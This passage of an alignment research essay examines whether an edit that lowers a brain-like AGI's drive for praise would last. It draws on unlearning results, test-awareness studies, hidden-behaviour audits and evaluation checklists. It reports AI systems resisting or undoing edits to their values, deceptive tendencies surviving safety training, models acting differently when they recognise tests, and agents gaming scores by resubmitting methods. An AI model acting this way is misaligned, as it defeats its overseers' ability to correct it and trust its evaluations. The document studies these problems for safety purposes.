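Unlike a brain-like AGI, none of these systems has a learned-value component that it uses to choose actions. The method that trained the maze agent normally also trains an estimate of future reward, but the trained agent doesn't use that estimate to choose its moves. A language model's tendency to flatter is spread through the same weights as its knowledge of what flattery is.

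Storing values in a separate component should make some editing errors less likely. The engineers could lower the value of praise without affecting the system's ability to recognise it, which would probably avoid the apparent mistake with the cheese vector. The link between flawed code and malice may also be specific to systems that learned from human writing, where careless or hostile characters tend to be bad in several ways. A component trained by reward would have no such reason to connect the two unless its rewards had linked them.

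It would not prevent all spillover. Byrnes's weighted average is a simplification, and the real component would probably be a neural network in which each weight affects the output for many concepts. Changing its output for praise would then shift its output for similar concepts too, much as Li and colleagues found with similar questions. If Wentworth is right that beliefs and desires share one structure, the experiments on language models become more relevant. Either way, we should not assume that a figure such as "a quarter as far" applies to a brain-like AGI.

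### Choosing what to activate

In the brain, which memory changes depends mainly on the reminder, as in Doyère's experiment with two sounds. An engineer's edit changes only the weights it targets, but the engineer uses a recording to choose those weights, so the choice of examples to record matters about as much as the choice of reminder does in the brain.

The engineers could record the system's activity during pairs of conversations that are identical except that the user praises the system in one, and keep only the activity that differs. The cheese vector came from a contrast of this kind, but it worked in another maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The pairs would therefore need to cover many kinds of praise from many kinds of user.

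The engineers would also have to choose between reminding the system of a cue and reminding it of the outcome. Outcome reminders had the broader effect in people and rats. To remind the system of the outcome, the engineers could trigger the reward for approval and record every concept that becomes active. This might reveal the separate value attached to agreeing with users, which a recording of praise alone would miss. But the same reward may also have taught the system to be useful, so editing all the recorded concepts would weaken that too. A sensible compromise would be to use the outcome to find candidates and then edit them one at a time.

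Neither kind of recording would reveal a habit of flattery that runs without activating the concept of praise. To find one, the engineers would have to record the system while it flattered someone who could not reward it, and look for what was driving the behaviour.

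## Would the edited drive stay edited?

Even if the engineers find the right concept, cut the value of praise from 0.89 to 0.2 and disturb nothing else, the drive could come back. The reward function could train it again, the edit might have suppressed the old value without removing it, or the system might restore the drive on purpose.

### Relearning from the same reward

If the reward function still scores praise as 1, the edit has created a prediction error of 0.8. Each instance of praise from a user corrects a fifth of the remaining error, so the value climbs to 0.36, 0.49, 0.59, 0.67 and 0.74 over the first five. After nine it is back at 0.89. The original learning took ten pairings, so the edit only returned the value to where it stood after the first pairing. If the edit had cut the value to 0, recovery would have taken one more pairing.

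The edit still works better than extinction. Four pairings in the training setting brought the net value back to 0.87 after extinction, but only to 0.67 after the edit. The difference is small, though, if users praise the system every day.

A smoker would be in the same position if a drug had truly weakened her craving but cigarettes still delivered nicotine. Fear of a harmless spider is an easier case because the spider never bites, so nothing retrains the fear.

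An edit that conflicts with the reward function lasts only if the engineers keep repeating it, change the reward function, or stop the system from learning.

Repeating the edit is the simplest option. Keeping the value of praise below 0.5 would require a reset after every second occasion, and each reset could hit the wrong concept or disturb a neighbouring one. Later edits may also undo earlier ones. The nearest evidence comes from machine unlearning, in which engineers try to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. In *CATA* (2026), a model lost its ability to recognise one class of items after another, as intended, but later removals partly restored its accuracy on the classes removed earlier.

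Changing the reward function would solve the problem in this example. If praise scored 0.2, the edited value would already be correct and there would be no error to learn from. The edit would then only save the system from acting on its old value while it relearned. But the engineers would have to write a good reward function, and the difficulty of doing that is what made editing appealing in the first place. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes challenges readers to write a reward function that would make a system support human well-being, and offers to explain how the system could exploit whatever they write.

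### What it costs to stop the learning

Byrnes thinks a useful AGI has to keep learning about the world, but that engineers might switch off the separate process that updates its desires. This might make the system less capable, because it uses those updates to store the value of useful steps. He thinks engineers could instead allow the updates but keep the resulting desires too weak to override the ones that matter.

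Choosing when to stop is harder. In ordinary machine learning, engineers often stop training early because a model tends to learn the simple, general pattern before the quirks of its data. Byrnes doubts that a system would learn good motives first. People get annoyed when they catch a system misleading them, so "don't get caught being misleading" fits the feedback better than "don't be misleading", and he expects the system to learn it first. Stopping early would then preserve the wrong desire. The desire that gets frozen may also depend on the order of the system's experiences, or even on the random numbers used at the start of training, which makes it hard to predict.

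The larger problem is that a frozen value stays attached to a concept that keeps changing. This affects Byrnes's plan for human flourishing, and it would also affect a system that engineers had made to value being corrigible, meaning helpful and open to correction. Byrnes gives the example of persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to abandon the faith, which fits some of what people mean by "corrigible" and clashes with the rest. Without human reactions to consult, the system might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also build new concepts that start with no value, and so become indifferent. Byrnes expects such failures to be severe, but concedes that he has no crisp argument for this. Some other researchers expect milder failures.

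Engineers might prefer to freeze only the value of praise. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the drive can then shift to something else. Suppose users praise the system when it agrees with them, and agreement starts with a value of 0. With praise fixed at 0.2, an error of 0.8 remains, so the value of agreement rises instead. After five occasions agreement is worth 0.54. Praise and agreement together are worth 0.74, the same value praise alone would have reached without the freeze. Repeatedly resetting praise would have a similar effect, because each reset increases the error again. Freezing one value is therefore safe only if the engineers also monitor which other values the same reward is changing.

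### Suppressed or removed?

An edit could also appear to work while leaving the old value in place. If the value component is a neural network, engineers might change its last layers so that it gives 0.2 for praise, while the earlier layers keep everything that produced 0.89. A little more training might then restore the old value much faster than the arithmetic above suggests. The closest biological case is the mice whose lost fear returned under blue light.

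Most of the evidence from artificial systems is about knowledge rather than drives, and it comes from language models, which are not brain-like. But the experiments do test whether engineers can permanently remove something from a network's weights.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, a freely available model, to remove sets of facts such as the years in which twentieth-century events took place. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the removed facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Knowing the year of one event does not reveal the year of another, so correct answers on the last fifth had to come from something still in the weights.

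For knowledge from the model's original training, accuracy recovered to at least 88% of the level the untouched model reached after the same retraining. For invented birthdays taught to the model by fine-tuning, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%, but the third left most of the information recoverable. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes rather superficial changes that are easier to reverse, though they tried only one such set of facts. A drive that an AGI had learned over a long period of reward would probably be more like the original knowledge.

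They also checked the test on a model that must still have contained the information. They taught it birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays quickly brought it back to 83%. The test can still miss hidden knowledge if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network, so failing to recover a fact does not prove that it is gone.

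Doshi and Stickland (2024) found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that even training on unrelated data almost completely restored what two unlearning methods had removed. This fits the argument by Jain and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves those abilities in place.

Ji and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for behaviour in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024). They trained models towards the behaviour that developers want, saving copies along the way. Training a later copy to behave like an earlier one was easier than the reverse, as measured by the error during training, in every model and dataset they tried. They attribute this to the original training text, which influences the model much more than the examples used to improve behaviour because there is far more of it. If that is right, the same asymmetry would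 apply to a brief edit of a drive that a system had learned from years of reward.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work mostly confirms that the knowledge returns, and has begun to explain why. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied a range of unlearning methods to several models, then briefly trained each model further. After a single removal request, Yi-6B lost up to 21 percentage points of accuracy on the removed material, and the further training recovered nearly all of it. The table shows what happened after many requests. Before any removal, accuracy was 78.9% on the material to be removed and 65.5% on other material.

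| Removal from Yi-6B | Removed material, after removal | Removed material, after relearning | Other material, after removal | Other material, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate settings, 100 requests | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Aggressive settings, 100 requests | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Method that changes selected weights, 50 requests | 27.8% | 31.5% | 51.4% | 53.5% |

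With moderate settings, the model seemed to have lost almost everything, but it had lost nothing important. Brief retraining on only the removed material raised its accuracy on the other material from 6.2% to 65.0%, an improvement that such brief training could hardly have taught from scratch. With aggressive settings, the loss was permanent, but the model also lost everything else it could do.

The last row comes closest to what an engineer would want, since the targeted knowledge stayed mostly lost and other abilities fell by 12 to 14 points. But this model faced an easier test, because its relearning used only unrelated data. In the main experiments, relearning with as little as a tenth of the removed material restored performance. Xu and colleagues call the result only "seemingly irreversible".

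*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers one explanation for why unlearned knowledge returns. Standard methods mainly alter the few dominant directions that account for most of the variation in a model's activity, and further training easily reverses these changes. Changes along minor directions last better, and models treated with a method that targets them recovered less knowledge on three sets of test questions. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes another method that slows the return of knowledge, but it still falls short of retraining a model without the unwanted data.

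*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why loosely related text can be enough to bring back removed knowledge. Training on a text also strengthens whatever the model represents as similar to it. If the old knowledge is still in the weights, text on the same topic can strengthen it even without containing any of the removed facts. In the praise example, rewards for politeness or popularity could then revive a suppressed liking for praise. The account applies to knowledge gained by fine-tuning and may not hold for knowledge from the original training.

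### Never learning it in the first place

The most durable results so far come from keeping unwanted knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their stronger filter discarded about 8% of the original training documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

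They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia text also quickly weakened those safeguards, but it did not teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. This suggests that unlearning is fragile mostly because of what earlier training leaves behind.

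The filtered models could still use the information when someone put it in the prompt. Similarly, an AGI that had never come to like praise might still flatter people if it worked out that flattery served another goal.

In a brain-like AGI, the counterpart of filtering would be a reward function that had never rewarded praise. If engineers only left praise out of the AGI's training, it would start learning to value praise when it first received a compliment. Filtering also doesn't help engineers who discover an unwanted drive after training, unless they are willing to retrain from scratch.

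### Would the system restore the drive itself?

Language models in these experiments regain knowledge because somebody trains them, but a capable AGI might undo an edit on its own initiative. The argument for this is theoretical, and it starts from the fact that an agent has to judge any plan, including a plan to change its values, by its current values.

Byrnes imagines a man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and is partway through a long disarmament project. Someone offers him a drug that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. He refuses because he foresees that he would abandon the project, which is a bad outcome by his present values. The same reasoning applies to any agent with goals about the distant future, and Byrnes thinks an AI without such goals would be too ineffective to count as AGI.

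Whether the system would try to prevent an edit that lowers the value it places on praise depends largely on what exactly it wants. If it just enjoys praise when it comes, the edit threatens none of its plans. But if it wants a future in which a great many people praise it, it has a reason to prevent the edit, which would threaten its plans for that future.

After the edit, the argument works in the engineers' favour. The system judges plans by a value of 0.2, so it has little reason to restore the old value of 0.89. It might also protect the new value from the reward function, as Byrnes protects himself from a craving by avoiding cigarettes. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration" and notes that it is good or bad for the designers depending on whether they like the values it preserves.

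The main dangers are what the system did before the edit and what the edit missed. A system that expected the edit might have built a successor with its old values, or given itself a way to undo updates. If the engineers lowered the value of praise but left a strong desire to be popular, the system might notice that people liked it better when it flattered them, and deliberately rebuild the habit of flattery.

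Byrnes also does not think resistance is inevitable. An agent can have other desires alongside its long-term goals, and some of these may lead it to accept or seek a change. People often look back on how their values have shifted over decades and think they have become wiser, though cynics might say they are rationalising something they could not have prevented. Smokers who volunteer for treatment because they want to stop wanting cigarettes may be a better example. One of Byrnes's readers suggested that people resist a change mostly when they distrust the process behind it, and will accept even a large change if they can see that the process serves what they care about.

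If so, an AGI that cared more about being useful than about praise might welcome an edit that reduced its liking for praise. The system would resist most when the unwanted drive was its strongest, because no other value would outweigh that drive when it judged the edit.

Even an AGI that welcomes its first few edits might resist later ones. It might accept correction at first because it wants to be honest and cooperative, which is a desire about how to behave, not about what the future should contain. Byrnes believes an AGI needs both kinds of desire, but one of the failures he discusses in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* is that, in the long run, desires about the future could crowd out desires about how to behave.

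## How could anyone check that the edit had worked?

Suppose the engineers have cut the value of praise from 0.89 to 0.2, and the AGI stops flattering its testers. The edit may have worked, or it may have left the old value in place and added an opposing one that masks it, as extinction does. It may also have stopped the system from recognising praise, as the cheese vector seems to have done with cheese. Or perhaps the system noticed the test and held back its flattery. The testers would see the same unflattering replies in every case.

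A rat that has stopped freezing poses the same problem. Schroyens and colleagues argue that behaviour can never prove that reconsolidation occurred, but their criteria and the return tests can still rule out many alternatives, and most of them also apply to an edited AGI.

### A checklist for an edited system

Three of the seven criteria concern when to intervene, which doesn't matter for a weight that engineers can rewrite at any time. The other four criteria and the return tests give the checks below. The engineers would run each check on a separate copy of the system.

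| Check | What the engineers do | Result if the edit worked | Result that signals a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited copy | Give it the same tests | It flatters as before | It flatters little, so the tests don't provoke the drive |
| Sham edit | Change randomly chosen weights by a similar amount | It flatters as before | It flatters less, so any disturbance has this effect |
| Edit to another drive | Lower a different value by 0.69 | It loses that drive and still flatters | It flatters less, so the effect is not specific |
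| New contexts | Use settings and kinds of user absent from the recordings | Flattery stays low | Flattery returns, so the old value is still active there |
| Delay | Let the edited copy work for weeks without rewarding praise | Flattery stays low | Flattery returns, so something else is rebuilding it |
| Renewed reward | Trigger the approval reward without any praise, then test | Little changes | Flattery jumps back, so the old value probably survived |
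| Speed of relearning | Reward praise again | The value climbs as it would for a new concept | The value climbs much faster |

The engineers would also measure the system's other drives in every copy, since an edit could remove the flattery and damage something else.

In the two-weight example, the relearning check could distinguish a lowered acquisition weight from a hidden one, though the two systems behave identically beforehand. If the edit really lowered the acquisition weight to 0.2, two rewarded occasions raise the value to 0.49. If the acquisition weight is still 0.89 and an opposing weight of 0.69 hides it, the same two occasions raise the net value to 0.71, assuming the opposing weight falls at the earlier rate of 0.4.

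Fast relearning is ambiguous here, as it was in animals, because an AGI that has met praise many times may learn about it quickly even after a perfect edit. For a fairer comparison, the engineers could take another familiar concept that had never had a high value, set its value to 0.2, and reward it in the same way.

The engineers should also try the checklist on a copy in which they know the drive survives. They could make one by extinguishing the liking for praise in the training setting and leaving the acquisition weight alone. If this copy passes, the checklist is too weak to show whether the edit worked. Deeb and Roger checked their test of unlearning in a similar way.

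### How much difference counts?

An AI system may answer the same question differently each time, so even two identical copies may not flatter equally often. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) deals with this by borrowing methods from laboratory measurement. Kaplan fine-tuned two small language models on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful answers, then asked them questions such as whether they would accept more resources or autonomy than a task needed.

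Kaplan asked each model every question twice. Any difference between the two sets of answers must be noise, and its size shows how large a real change has to be for the test to detect it. When he found no difference between two models, he reported how large a difference the test could have missed. His sham control for the models trained on harmful advice was a model trained only on correct advice.

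Kaplan measured how far training moved each model's activity along a direction associated with power-seeking. In one model, the sham training, which used correct advice, moved this reading without making the model's behaviour less aligned. The harmful content then moved it further, but only by about half as much. Without the sham, he might have mistaken most of the movement for a change in the drive. Likewise, a large change in an internal reading after an edit may have little to do with praise.

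### Drives that a test can miss

Kaplan's main result is that letting a model reason step by step before it answers can hide the effects of harmful training, and testers could easily overlook this setting. With reasoning on, a version of one of his models, Qwen3.5-9B, trained on 75% harmful advice gave the aligned answer about as often as the version trained on correct advice, to within 3 percentage points. With reasoning off, the same weights gave the aligned answer 30 points less often. About 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the difference.

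Kaplan does not think the model was concealing bad intentions, because its reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers. One of his explanations is that the harmful examples contained no reasoning, so training mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning first. Whatever the cause, engineers should test an edited AGI both when it has little time to think and when it can plan, because planning might lead it to avoid flattery for other reasons while the old value stayed at 0.89.

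Kaplan also describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues that closely resembles renewal. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more generally. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. An evaluator who used only chat questions would have missed this, much as an experimenter who tests a rat only in the extinction room would miss its remaining fear.

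In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained deceptive behaviour into language models and found that it persisted through safety training. Barez, Wu and colleagues cite this work in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, when they argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to sophisticated failures. Hubinger's experiment shows that safety training can leave a hidden tendency in place, but it doesn't measure how often such tendencies arise on their own, because his group planted this one deliberately.

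### Systems that recognise a test

A test is even less informative if the system can tell that it is being tested. An AGI that wanted a future full of praise would have a reason to pass, since failing might lead to another edit.

Current language models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. The models' AUROC scores were between 0.76 and 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each family of closed models, the newest did best.

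An ability to recognise tests matters only if it changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on this, which is mixed. In 2025 work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, Schoen and colleagues added or removed passages in which a model reasoned that it was being tested. This changed how often the model took covert actions, so the belief itself affected behaviour. But in 2026 Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to the reasoning of freely available models and found at most small effects on their answers.

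Evaluators often look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it believes it is being tested. Li and colleagues report that the rate at which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

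A model that stops mentioning tests may still recognise them. The UK AI Security Institute compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate at which the models brought up testing unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so the newer model would have looked less aware of tests to anyone who read only its reasoning.

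Engineers might get around this by directly changing the system's belief that it is being tested. Kaplan cites work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. To do the same with an AGI, engineers would first have to find the activity that represents "this is a test".

### Reading the values directly

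Using exact copies of an AGI, engineers can repeat a test thousands of times from the same starting point, which neuroscientists can't do with a rat. Engineers can also compare every weight before and after the edit.

If the AGI has a separate value component, developers could also check the edit without relying on the system's behaviour. They would record its thoughts in many settings, feed them to the component and read the scores. These scores would be harder to fake for a system that behaved well only during tests, because it uses the same component to choose its actions.

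But a score of 0.2 for a pattern labelled "praise" is reassuring only if the pattern really represents praise. Barez and colleagues warn that the "interpretability gap", the distance between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it, may widen as models grow.

Donnelly and colleagues measured how well current tools can detect, from a model's internal activity, whether it takes a prompt for a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer when it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They could then check whether the tools predicted the sign. The tools came from the original model and contained no information about what the sign meant.

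| Tool | How it reads activity | Best median score (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A simple classifier trained on the activity | 0.66 |
| Jacobian lens | Translates activity into the words it makes more likely | 0.72 |
| Activation oracle | A language model that answers questions about the activity | 0.63 |

On one of the four sets of prompts, none of these three versions did detectably better than guessing. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Donnelly and colleagues report the best of many versions of each tool.

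The label may be partly at fault. The section sign appeared mostly on questions with an exam-like format, and its appearance had little relation to whether the original model had suspected someone of testing its intentions. The tools may therefore have detected a kind of test awareness that the sign did not mark. Even so, the experiment used an easy case, with conspicuous cues and one well-defined state. A drive such as wanting approval is probably harder to read.

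Training a tool on the system it is meant to inspect may not help. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles trained on activity from models that persistently represented a hidden concept. These oracles could develop a blind spot for the concept rather than specialize in it. Similarly, an oracle trained on an AGI that always wanted praise might learn to treat that drive as background.

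### Audits with a known answer

Nobody can yet independently confirm a reading of a model's internals, so researchers have tested auditors on models in which they planted something themselves. For a 2025 audit, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model, and human teams cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

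Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator talked to each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text, without the usual chat format. Tools that read internal activity helped with some of the easier models, but made the investigator slightly worse on models trained more strongly against confession.

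In one failed investigation, a tool showed activity related to the formats of programming tests. This pointed directly to the hidden habit of writing code that only passes the tests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed it. An engineer checking an edited system for a liking for praise would already know what to look for, which should make the search easier.

Models that flattered everyone were easy to catch in ordinary conversation. Others gave people who worked at Anthropic only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else, and the investigator rarely caught these this way. When it used a tool that made the models write the user's side of the conversation, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another, because the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic. The new contexts in the checklist should therefore include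 different kinds of people as well as different tasks.

These audits measure how often an investigator finds something that is there. Engineers need that figure before they declare a drive absent, because a failed search means little if the same search would miss a surviving drive half the time. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow training may leave clearer traces than a tendency that developed more diffusely, so the success rates could overstate how often an investigator would find a drive learned over years.

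### How one study scored success and side effects

The most systematic recent attempt to change unwanted tendencies and check the results is an Anthropic study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner). Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten problems, including sycophancy, deception and power-seeking. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small language model for about 30 minutes and received a score.

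For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model resists sycophancy 60% of the time and training raises this to 70%, the method has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. For each problem, the researchers combined these shares across three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. Shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0, so a method that left any one form of the problem untouched scored 0.

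They also tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen and in longer conversations with Petri, an automated auditor. The methods did better than the original model on the unseen benchmark for all ten problems, and usually in the conversations too. These are good checks of whether an edit holds in new contexts. But the methods often reduced a problem without coming close to removing it. In the sycophancy runs they report for comparison, the complete system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap.

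Their rule for side effects was weaker. It rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions fell entirely below the original model's. A noisy test has wide intervals, so it misses more damage. Kaplan's approach of stating how much damage the test could have missed would be stricter. Testing these three abilities also provides little evidence about other drives.

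A smaller experiment came closer to the checklist. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8, and the researchers rejected any solution that clearly worsened any of the ten problems, made the model more aware of tests or made it refuse more harmless requests. The winning solution used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% in Petri's conversations, compared with 72% for the released model. Chen and colleagues warn that this covers only the ten problems and does not measure alignment as a whole.

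If engineers try many methods, some may pass by luck. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score. Engineers who tried dozens of edits and kept the first one to pass would be doing much the same thing, even with honest intentions. They could guard against this by holding back some contexts and testing only their final choice in them.

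Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is the most important test for a brain-like AGI that keeps learning from reward.
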